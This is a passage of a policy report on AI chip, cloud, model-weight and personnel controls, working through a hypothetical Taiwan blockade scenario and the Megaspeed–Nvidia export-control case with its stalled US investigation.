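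Engineers can diagnose a fault without being able to send the model weights out of the building. Suppose a team takes 2,000 privileged actions a week, and only 20 of them could move weights, change who has access or switch off monitoring. If a second approval takes five minutes, checking all 2,000 would take 167 hours a week, while checking only those 20 would take less than two hours and let the team keep its broad access for everything else.

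Emergencies need an exception to the requirement for a second approval. A company can let one engineer act alone if the system immediately alerts somebody outside the team, who then reviews every use of the exception. An insider could still steal a model this way, but doing so would trigger the alert. The reviewer should also count how often the team uses the exception, because routine use would in practice eliminate the second approval.

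In very small teams, the approvers may be close friends who agree to a request as a favour, as Ding's colleague did with the badge. The second approval could then come from another department. An AI model from a different developer could also check the request at any hour, as long as the engineers it checks cannot change its instructions.

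## A worked scenario: a Taiwan crisis

The remaining cause on the dependency map comes from outside the control system. If China cut Taiwan off, the supply of new AI chips, the agencies that police them and the engineers who make them would all be strained at the same time. Some layers of control might fail, while others might work better than they do now.

Nobody has seen such a crisis, so the evidence for each step needs a label. A step is documented if it has happened or a published record supports it, modelled if it comes from a war game or an economic model, and conjectured if it is only an inference.

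### Three cases

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard ships spend some weeks stopping and inspecting vessels bound for Taiwan. In a blockade, Chinese forces stop nearly all ships and aircraft for some months. In a war, China invades, and missiles, power cuts or sabotage disable chip plants. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, argues that China is more likely to begin with inspections than with a sudden blockade or invasion.

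How much harm a quarantine does depends on whether merchant ships keep sailing. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, which presents a joint report with the German Marshall Fund, describes a scenario of several weeks in which US warships escort merchant ships to Taiwan without incident and both sides then back down. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) instead assumes that commercial traffic stops once China has seized several ships. The study covers 26 war games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In all the scenarios, Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about 10 days. Without new deliveries, coal lasted 7 weeks and oil 20 weeks. If shipping companies stay away, even a quarantine could leave chip plants short of power.

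The games simulated 20 weeks, excluded nuclear weapons and used no classified data. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, 40 per cent of the ships bound for Taiwan were lost. Taiwan's electricity could fall to 20 per cent of normal, which would stop all manufacturing, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). With US intervention, convoys kept the island supplied in most scenarios, often with heavy losses of ships and aircraft. Two of the five games in which players could escalate freely ended in general war, so a blockade may soon turn into a wider conflict.

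Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled the loss of output in the first year:

| Case | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| War between the United States and China | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% |

The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. The model assumes that both the blockade and the war last a year, although Bloomberg Economics thinks that a blockade would end much sooner and that a war of a few months is plausible. It also assumes that factories that use chips cut output as fast as their chip supply falls, and the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific. Stockpiles would reduce the losses, and a crash in AI shares could increase them. A quarantine lasting several weeks would probably cost more than higher tension and much less than a year's blockade.

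Bloomberg Economics considers both war and a full blockade unlikely for now. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, reports that many analysts put the probability of an invasion within ten years at 10 per cent or more, which works out to at least about 1 per cent a year.

### Taiwan's share of AI chips

Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do an AI system's calculations, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips at 62 per cent, based on 2024 data and probably a broader definition of "cutting-edge". The higher figure is the better guide for AI because Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

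A finished AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins the logic chip to stacks of fast memory. Nearly every major AI chip uses a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security. TSMC does this work in Taiwan. The memory comes mainly from South Korea, whose shipping would also suffer in a war.

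TSMC's plants in Arizona could replace only a small part of this today. The first plant has made chips in volume since late 2024 on a 4-nanometre process, the generation used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that this plant is also making over 100 million chips for Apple this year. Nvidia's newest AI chips, the Vera Rubin generation, need the 3-nanometre process, which TSMC expects its second plant to run in volume in the second half of 2027. It expects its third plant to make still more advanced chips by the end of the decade.

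The first Arizona packaging plant is in early construction. TSMC aims to offer CoWoS packaging there before 2029, according to Orion Investment Real Estate's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. Until then, a blockade could also hold up AI chips made in Phoenix, because most of them would have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

The longer-term forecasts are modest too. Lien Hsien-ming, a leading Taiwanese economist, expects less than 15 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to bne IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026). Arizona should have about 30 per cent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once TSMC finishes the plants it announced before this July, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*.

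### Loss of supply and loss of control

A layer fails only if barred companies get past it on a scale that matters, and a blockade can make that less likely by cutting the supply of chips to everyone. Suppose a million AI chips a year go to data centres in Southeast Asia and smugglers divert 3 per cent of them, or 30,000. In a blockade, shipments fall to 200,000 a year and overworked inspectors miss twice as much, so smugglers divert 6 per cent, but that gives barred companies only 12,000 chips.

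| | Quarantine | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of new chips | Delays, and idle plants if fuel runs out (modelled) | Loss of most of Taiwan's output (modelled) | Loss of Taiwan's output for a year (modelled), perhaps longer (conjectured) |
| Chip layer | Stricter licensing, unless a deal relaxes it (conjectured) | Fewer new chips to divert, more trade in used ones (conjectured) | US trade with China stops (modelled), smuggling continues through third countries (conjectured) |
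| Cloud layer | Little change (conjectured) | Cloud companies ration capacity and turn away doubtful customers (conjectured) | Governments decide who gets capacity (conjectured) |
| Weight layer | More attempts to steal models (conjectured) | A stolen model saves more training time (conjectured) | Chinese hackers no longer fear diplomatic costs (conjectured) |
| Personnel layer | Slower visas (conjectured) | Recruiters approach idle engineers (conjectured) | Evacuated engineers need urgent vetting (conjectured) |

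The table shows that little of the scenario rests on modelling. War games and economic studies cover ships, fuel and output, but almost all of the scenario's claims about the controls are conjecture.

### Smuggled chips and rationed clouds

Scarcity already affects prices. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though much faster chips had come out since. A blockade would push the price of all AI chips up further, including smuggled ones, but that would not necessarily make smuggling more profitable.

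Suppose a reseller in Malaysia can sell a server lawfully for $300,000 or to a barred Chinese company for $400,000. The reward for breaking the law is $100,000. If scarcity raises the lawful price to $600,000 and the Chinese company offers $700,000, the reward is still $100,000. The reward grows only if barred buyers raise their offers by more than lawful buyers do. They might, because they have fewer alternatives, but they would be bidding against American companies, five of which planned to spend almost $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026.

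A shortage would also change where smugglers look for chips. When a distributor sells new servers, its staff can check the buyer. If hardly any new servers arrive, a barred company would have to buy used ones from data centres. Moving those machines to China would still require a licence, but there would be no American seller who might question the buyer. Chip controls would then depend much more on knowing where existing chips are.

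Taiwan's enforcement would weaken too. The Keelung District Prosecutors Office, which brought the August case over Nvidia servers (Institute for the Study of War, *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026*, 2026), would have more urgent work in a blockaded port. Weaker enforcement would matter little while almost nothing leaves the island, but much more once the blockade ends and every customer wants its delayed order at once.

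Cloud companies would have to decide who gets the remaining capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so a few managers would make most of these decisions. Companies have rationed capacity before. In 2026 Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy hours, and TSMC reserved factory capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple.

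Rationing of this kind would probably strengthen cloud controls. A cloud company loses money by turning away a doubtful customer when it has spare machines, but not when it has a waiting list. A new company in Singapore with unclear owners would go to the back of the queue even if nobody suspected it of anything. In a war, the US government could also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put military orders first, and would want to know who was using the remaining capacity.

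The weak point would be subletting. A customer who signed a long contract before the crisis would hold capacity worth far more than the contract price, and could profit by renting it to someone else. The cloud company would have checked who owns the customer, but may never learn of the subtenant.

### Stolen models and displaced engineers

The motive to steal weights would probably grow. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes nearly ten months on 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If a shortage leaves a barred company with 5,000, the same run takes more than nineteen months, so stealing a finished model saves it twice as much time. The stolen model would also stay useful for longer, because the shortage would slow the training of its successors. The company would still need chips to run it.

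A war would also weaken the restraint China's government has in peacetime, when a theft traced to its hackers can bring sanctions or spoil a negotiation. But the hackers would have other work. Bloomberg Economics expects China to open an invasion with massive cyberattacks or by cutting undersea cables, and the people who can break into a power company may be the same ones who can break into an AI laboratory. Laboratories could also take their most valuable models off the network, which they would be unlikely to do in an ordinary year.

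The hardest problem for personnel controls may be the engineers who know how to run Taiwan's chip plants. *Report evaluating Taiwan's tactics*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines four ways to keep China from taking over the industry during an invasion: destroying the plants, sabotaging them, evacuating essential staff and defending the island's sovereignty by other means. Evacuation would preserve the engineers' knowledge, but many people would have to move to new employers quickly.

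Suppose 4,000 engineers arrive in Arizona, where TSMC has a little over 3,500 employees. If investigators can vet 200 of the arrivals a month, the last engineer would wait 20 months. A company that needs its new plant running would let most of them start work before checking them. Very few would need a deemed-export licence, so the employer's own vetting would be almost the only control.

Governments could also overreact. Many researchers at American AI laboratories were born in China, and in a war the government would face pressure to exclude them. Excluding them would remove some possible insider threats but send other researchers home with everything they know. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California. It accused him of communist sympathies in 1950 and in 1955 let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

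### What the invasion of Ukraine shows about enforcement

The nearest precedent for a sudden surge in export enforcement came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. BIS received budget increases in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and GAO names the Russia controls as one of the two main uses of that money.

This does not show that BIS neglected AI chips. BIS introduced the chip controls in October 2022, less than eight months after the invasion, so the work on Russia did not prevent a major new rule on China. GAO's figures cover additional money and do not show whether existing agents and engineers dropped other cases.

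In 2022, work on Russia competed with work on China. In a Taiwan crisis, China would be the target, so an agent investigating a server reseller in Malaysia would already be doing crisis work. But the task would be far larger, since the United States exported over $140 billion of goods to China in 2024, compared with about $6 billion to Russia in 2021. If Washington banned most exports to China, BIS would have to watch for aircraft parts, machine tools and missile components as well as AI servers, and the military would probably want the missile components stopped first.

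The result depends heavily on how well enforcement holds up. Suppose that in a blockade the weight layer fails with probability 0.3 and the personnel layer with 0.2, instead of the usual 0.1 for each. A barred company then gets a model with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If enforcement stays strong, the chip layer still fails with probability 0.1. If rationing also halves the cloud layer's failure probability to 0.05, the company gets computing power with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145, and both the model and computing power with probability 6.4 per cent. If enforcement agents turn to other goods, so that the chip layer fails with probability 0.3 and the cloud layer with 0.1, the company gets both with probability 16.3 per cent. In an ordinary year, the probability of getting both is 3.6 per cent.

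A crisis with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year raises the long-run average only from 3.6 to 3.7 per cent, even in the worse case, but it matters because of its effects in the year it happens.

On the dependency map, a blockade lasting months is rated "partial" for the chip, weight and personnel layers and "none" for the cloud layer, which may grow stronger. All four ratings are conjectures, and the chip rating is the least certain because a shortage of chips to smuggle could outweigh the effect of weaker checks.

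### The United States and China over two years

American companies would enter a crisis with far more chips than Chinese ones. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data but measures electrical power, which puts China's share at about 11 per cent. The second figure is probably higher because the chips in China do less computing per watt.

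*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion would nevertheless hurt Western AI much more than China's, because the West depends on Taiwan for new chips while China is building its own industry. This is plausible for growth but ignores the chips already installed. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it kept tripling every year, a stock of 100 units would reach 900 in two years. Suppose Taiwan's output stops and plants elsewhere add only 20 units a year, 10 of them for the five large American companies and 5 made in China for Chinese buyers. After two years the world has 140 units, less than a sixth of the 900. The five American companies have gone from 71 to 91 units and China from 5 to 15. The American lead is still large, but it has shrunk from 14 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

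China might produce fewer than 5 units a year. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, lost Taiwanese materials, shipping disruption and export controls also hold back Chinese production, and China's manufacturers face a 30 per cent shortage of chips. But if China captured Taiwan's plants in working order and could keep them supplied, licences for finished chips would no longer protect much. Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington might extend its export controls to the island if China took over the industry, even peacefully. Controls on spare parts and chemicals for chip plants would then matter more than any of the four layers.

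The value of each layer would shift during those two years. In the first months, stopping new chips from reaching China would matter less because there would be so few of them, while the location of existing chips would matter more. The cloud layer would gain value throughout, since most of the world's AI computing power would still be in American data centres and renting would be the easiest way to get it. Weights would gain value for as long as new training runs were slow. Chipmaking knowledge would probably gain the most by the second year, when both countries would be trying to start up new plants with too few experienced people.

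### Preparations and their cost

Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that chips are hard to stockpile or replace, since a company that changes its supplier has to adapt and recertify its designs. If a chip can be rented out for $2 an hour, keeping 100,000 of them in a warehouse costs about $1.75 billion a year in lost rent, plus the cost of guarding them. A government could instead pay cloud companies for the right to take over part of their running capacity in an emergency. Either kind of reserve would ease the shortage but do little to stop smuggling or theft.

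It may be better to store fuel. Taiwan runs out of gas first, and FDD's study found that a blockade could halve the island's electricity within weeks and force a choice between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers, according to Fox News. CSIS recommends bigger reserves, stronger power infrastructure and contracts for gas tankers. A new tanker costs about $250 million, so ten would cost about $2.5 billion. The tankers would not help if China stopped every ship, but they might keep the chip plants running through a quarantine.

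Chip plants outside Taiwan reduce the shortage, and with it some of the reasons to smuggle chips or steal models. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. President Trump put the total at $365 billion on 4 December, but *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (Reuters, 2026) reports the company's statement that its planned investment had not changed. New plants take years to build, and packaging has to move along with chipmaking. They also bring thousands of people with valuable knowledge to one place, which gives personnel controls more to protect.

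BIS could keep a reserve of retired agents and specialists from other agencies, who would train for two weeks a year and take over AI cases when the regular staff turned to a wider embargo. BIS's 2027 request works out at about $450,000 per enforcement post. At that rate, 100 more full-time staff would cost $45 million a year, and 100 reservists would cost less than $2 million. The reserve would help the chip and cloud layers directly and the personnel layer a little. It should include engineers, because agents need technical findings to finish a case, and it should not rely on people whose own agencies would need them in a war.

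Two cheaper measures would have to be in place before a crisis began. A confidential register of large AI clusters abroad would help investigators find sublet capacity and used chips that had moved. The United States and Taiwan could also agree on which engineers to evacuate and vet them in advance. Vetting 1,000 engineers at $5,000 each would cost $5 million. But a Chinese recruiter who obtained the list would know exactly whom to approach, so it would need as much protection as model weights.

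## A worked case: Megaspeed, Nvidia and the stalled investigation

Unlike the Taiwan scenario, which relied mostly on conjecture, the case of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed has dates, trade records and sworn testimony, although people dispute much of what they mean. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips, and US investigators suspect it of sending some of them to China. The company says its business is legitimate and lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The diversion is still an allegation, as are most of the claims about why the investigation stalled.

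### From certification to the "no sell" list

In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls to cover companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. About three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, to a new Singapore company. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. McGuire, who takes this sequence from The New York Times, adds that Megaspeed had no customers at the time and had never run a data centre. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash.

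The Chinese technology company Alibaba then committed to becoming Megaspeed's main customer. Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because on paper the buyer was a Singapore company.

Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and agents from BIS and Singapore inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave these dates in a joint statement on 16 November. Megaspeed says Huang left the company on 30 August 2025.

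Nvidia has explained the June decision in more than one way. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to Alice Huang, told senators that Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official in 2026 that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia also told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the answer was no. These accounts can all be true if Nvidia had several reasons and asked the government before June.

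A private "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it. Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers, which resell them in finished machines. In November 2025, five months after the ban, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips worth about $787 million into Malaysia, according to trade records that Bloomberg examined. This was more than 50 times the threshold of the new cloud rule. McGuire suggests that the chips Megaspeed received after the ban may have come from Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The seller has not been publicly established. The records also don't show whether the chips went on to China.

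Nvidia says the ban is still in force, although Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements. In November 2026 Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. Nvidia named eight data-centre operators it had visited to check on Megaspeed's hardware, but two of them said they had none. Nvidia declined to comment on this. It had told Bloomberg in November 2025 that everything was where it should be, and a month later that it had checked more warehouses. Any official who relied on Nvidia's count underestimated what Megaspeed had by the equivalent of a very large data centre, although the low count does not mean that 50,000 chips are missing.

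### How the inquiry left Commerce

In August 2025, Teter emailed the BIS agents in charge of the investigation to ask about it. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The New York Times reported this on 9 November 2026, and Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reprints much of the article. Agents often talk to companies during an investigation, but these agents were alarmed that a company with an interest in the outcome had invoked their superior.

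The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case strictly by the book, according to a Commerce official cited in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). But some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia had broken procedure and might taint the case. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over.

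Teter also called Kessler that summer to ask whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. After a call from Nvidia's lawyer, someone told the investigators to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Commerce has not said who gave that order.

The two departments said in a joint statement that the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 inspection, and they did not mention Nvidia's email. This does not contradict the Times, since the handover came after both events and prosecutors normally lead once a case becomes criminal, but the accounts differ on the reason for the handover. If the Times is right, officials moved the case to protect it from a later claim of improper influence. The transfer would then be a sign that one safeguard worked,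 although the case lost the agents who knew it best.

The allegations CBS reported on 3 December are more serious. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), a source says smuggling cases "died inside Commerce". According to the extracts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. CBS also named Kessler among those who allegedly intervened. A spokesperson for Lutnick called the allegations "completely false", as EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026) reports.

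Some enforcement continued. The departments count 17 defendants charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. That count doesn't rule out dozens of other cases having stalled, because nobody outside the government knows how many cases there were or how many would normally have led to charges.

A shortage of staff could explain some of the delay, given how many cases each agent carries. But BIS had already spent months on Megaspeed and sent agents to Singapore, and no published account gives a lack of staff as the reason the case moved. The evidence here suggests the cause was the conduct of senior officials, or at least the fear of how that conduct would look in court.

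### What Jensen Huang and the Justice Department have said

On 3 December, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a very complicated supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports him saying that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planned to. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having misled investors and the public when Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. He replied that the statement was not a lie and that he had believed Megaspeed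 was not diverting chips. He could not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

His defence rests on what Nvidia believed, but what it should have noticed also matters under the law. In a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators quoted BIS guidance that "self-blinding", or avoiding bad information, does not protect a company from liability and can make a penalty worse. A buyer with almost no money and no experience, whose owner had changed four days earlier, would prompt questions in most compliance departments. The public record does not show what Nvidia asked at the time or what answers it got.

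The allegations about Alice Huang are even less settled. Two sources told Reuters that US intelligence agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security, and that the evidence so far suggested she had shared information but was not a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the press reports of espionage, and Beijing rejects them. Jensen Huang testified that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information, that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset, and that the US government had never warned him about her.

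Police in Singapore investigated her over suspected false declarations about server purchases but found insufficient evidence of an offence. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

On 6 December Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence that Jensen Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). He said investigators were targeting companies that buy Nvidia's products and move them to China, and that his view could change if new evidence emerged (Faisal, *Blanche Says DOJ Has No Evidence Nvidia or Jensen Huang Broke Laws*, 2026). He also denied that his department was investigating Lutnick.

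Blanche's statement is weaker evidence than the result of a finished inquiry into Nvidia would be. Three people told Reuters that the department had never formally investigated Jensen Huang, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). *DOJ Pressed on Trump's Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was 'Exonerated'* (Gooding, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked on 24 November whether it had, Blanche said he did not understand the question. His statement is still relevant, because prosecutors who had spent a year going through Megaspeed's records might have come across evidence against its supplier. The chairman of the House committee on China called Huang not credible, according to *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia 'because of who they are', not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

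### What failed in each layer

The tracing procedure identifies what each control depended on and whether another control depended on the same thing. Enforcement has its own row in the table because it supports several layers but is not itself a layer.

| | What is known or alleged | Did it fail? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layer | Megaspeed bought chips without licences as a Singapore company, and investigators suspect diversion | Yes, if people in China controlled Megaspeed or it sent them chips in large numbers | Sellers relied on ownership papers |
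| Cloud layer | Alibaba committed to be Megaspeed's main customer | Yes, if Alibaba used the computing power on a large scale | No rule against renting until November 2026 |
| Weight layer | No report that anyone took model weights | No known failure | None known |
| Personnel layer | US officials feared that Alice Huang passed on sensitive information about chips, and Jensen Huang denies giving her any | Unknown | Unknown |
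| Enforcement | BIS investigated from 2024, then paused at the Justice Department's request | It was slow, and the handover interrupted it | Disputed |

The chip and cloud rows depend on different facts. If Megaspeed was an independent Singapore company and kept every chip in Malaysia, the chip layer worked. But Alibaba could still have rented thousands of chips that it was not allowed to buy, and the cloud layer would have failed without anyone breaking the law. If people in China secretly controlled Megaspeed, both layers failed, and the sales needed licences that nobody had applied for.

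At most, the Megaspeed case shows failures in chip and cloud controls, the two layers that restrict computing power. It does not show that all four controls failed together, although it also involves an alleged spy and senior officials. Nobody is known to have stolen a model or tried to, and Megaspeed had no reported access to any laboratory's weights.

### Common cause, cascade or coincidence

Megaspeed's ownership papers are a clear candidate for a shared cause. If they were misleading, they could have deceived Nvidia, every server maker and every lender, even if these companies were independent of each other. Those checks were all in the chip layer, because there was no legal check on cloud customers at the time. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres apply the same headquarters test as chip sellers, so a company with papers as convincing as Megaspeed's could now get past both layers.

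Nvidia also had several roles in the case. It certified the buyer, supplied the chips, inspected the data centres and gave the government its figures. The count that was 50,000 too low shows the weakness of a government review that relies on the company's own information. The error may have been honest, since Nvidia depends on its partners for data about their sales.

The alleged interference at Commerce would be a narrower common cause, linking many failures within the chip layer. If CBS is right, the same few officials held up dozens of investigations into chips that foreign companies had allegedly sold to China illegally. Renting chips was legal, so there were no cloud cases to hold up, and the alleged interference is not evidence that the two layers failed together. If the same officials interfered today, they could weaken both layers, because BIS now enforces both rules.

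The links between renting and buying look more like a cascade, which may have run, unexpectedly, from the cloud layer to the chip layer, because Alibaba seems to have committed to renting the chips before Megaspeed had them. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash and could hardly have borrowed billions without a large customer, and Alibaba's commitment probably persuaded the lenders. The gap in cloud controls would then have contributed to the failure of chip controls by helping Megaspeed finance its purchases. The financing documents, which are not public, would show whether the lenders relied on the commitment.

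Other parts of the story may be coincidence. No published evidence shows that the affair, which has drawn most of the attention, led to a sale, a certification or a leak. Nvidia gave $25 million to President Trump's ballroom project a couple of months before the administration allowed sales of H200 chips to China. The timing is a good reason for Congress to ask questions, but it does not show that the donation caused the decision, and H200 sales to China were not part of Megaspeed's business.

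### What still worked, and how late

Several institutions did act. The table counts the months from November 2023, when Nvidia certified Megaspeed.

| Who acted | First known step | Months later | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Opened an investigation in 2024 | 2 to 13 | An inspection, then a pause |
| Nvidia | Put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 | 19 | Its own sales stopped, but supply from elsewhere continued |
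| Singapore | Joined the inspection in June 2025 | 19 | One warning and entry ban, with the investigation still open |
| Justice Department | Took over in the second half of 2025 | About 21 to 25 | A criminal inquiry with no reported charges |
| FBI | Received other stalled chip cases in 2025 | 14 to 25 | Unknown |
| Press | Bloomberg questioned Nvidia about Megaspeed's stock by November 2025 | 24 | Trade records and accounts of the halted inquiry |
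| Congress | Warren demanded information on chip enforcement in July 2026 | 32 | Hearings in December 2026 |

Although this case is about BIS's failings, BIS was first by a wide margin. Warren's demand, dated 23 July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), was about enforcement in general, and Congress did not question Jensen Huang in public until December 2026, 37 months after November 2023. By then an AI chip from 2023 was two generations old, and its users had already had most of the benefit.

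Several of the seven institutions drew on the same work, so they were not seven independent safeguards. The Justice Department took over a case that BIS agents had built. The FBI received findings from Commerce investigators, and much of what the Times and CBS reported came from current and former officials. If BIS had never opened its inquiry, the other institutions would have had far less information. Bloomberg's work with Malaysian trade records is an exception, because anyone with access to the records could have done it without help from Commerce.

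The Justice Department and the FBI answer to the same president as Lutnick. They were independent enough to pick up cases after Commerce stopped, so a second agency has some value even within one government. But while the investigation was still open, Commerce and Justice issued a joint statement praising Lutnick's and Blanche's leadership. Only the press, Congress and Singapore were outside the administration, and of these only Singapore could search premises.

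BIS could have acted quickly by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which binds every supplier, but it had not done so as of 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but agents had already inspected Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive in June 2025. A listing that summer could have made the $787 million of imports in November illegal without a licence. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

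### Gaps in the rules as a rival explanation

Much of this could have happened with honest officials and a well-staffed BIS, because the rules left so much open. A Singapore company could buy advanced chips without a licence, and Alibaba could rent them. According to McGuire, suppliers can also sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence, even though its parent is on the Entity List, because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Legis1 reports that in July Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, pressed Kessler on BIS guidance from May 2026 that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. On this reading, a series of separate gaps is enough to explain how Megaspeed got its chips, without any shared cause.

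The dates support this reading for the early part of the case. Lutnick took office in February 2025, more than a year after Nvidia certified Megaspeed, so he cannot have caused anything that happened in 2023 or 2024. To illustrate, if Megaspeed bought its chips at a steady rate over the 24 months from December 2023 to November 2025, interference that began with the August 2025 email could have affected only the last four months of purchases, or 17 per cent. Interference that began in March 2025 could have affected nine months, or 38 per cent. Even these figures assume that an unhindered inquiry would have stopped the sales at once.

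Gaps in the rules cannot explain why the inquiry changed hands or why dozens of other investigations stalled, if they did stall. They explain the sales only if Megaspeed's ownership was what its papers showed. If people in China controlled the company, the law already required a licence, and the failure was in checking who controlled it. The gaps may not be fully separate from each other, because the agency that wrote the chip rules also left renting unregulated for years after the problem was known.

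Judging by published rules and trade records, Megaspeed probably obtained most of its computing power through gaps in the rules. Decisions by a few companies and officials probably caused much of the delay in responding, but the evidence for this so far comes largely from unnamed officials, whose account Lutnick's spokesperson denies.

Some of the missing evidence may soon be public. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and senators could ask him for the date of the Justice Department's request, the reason it gave, and a list of the chip cases open in January 2025 with what happened to each. A staff shortage would be a poor explanation for the stall if Nvidia cases stopped while cases with no connection to Nvidia moved at the normal speed, and a much better one if all cases slowed equally.
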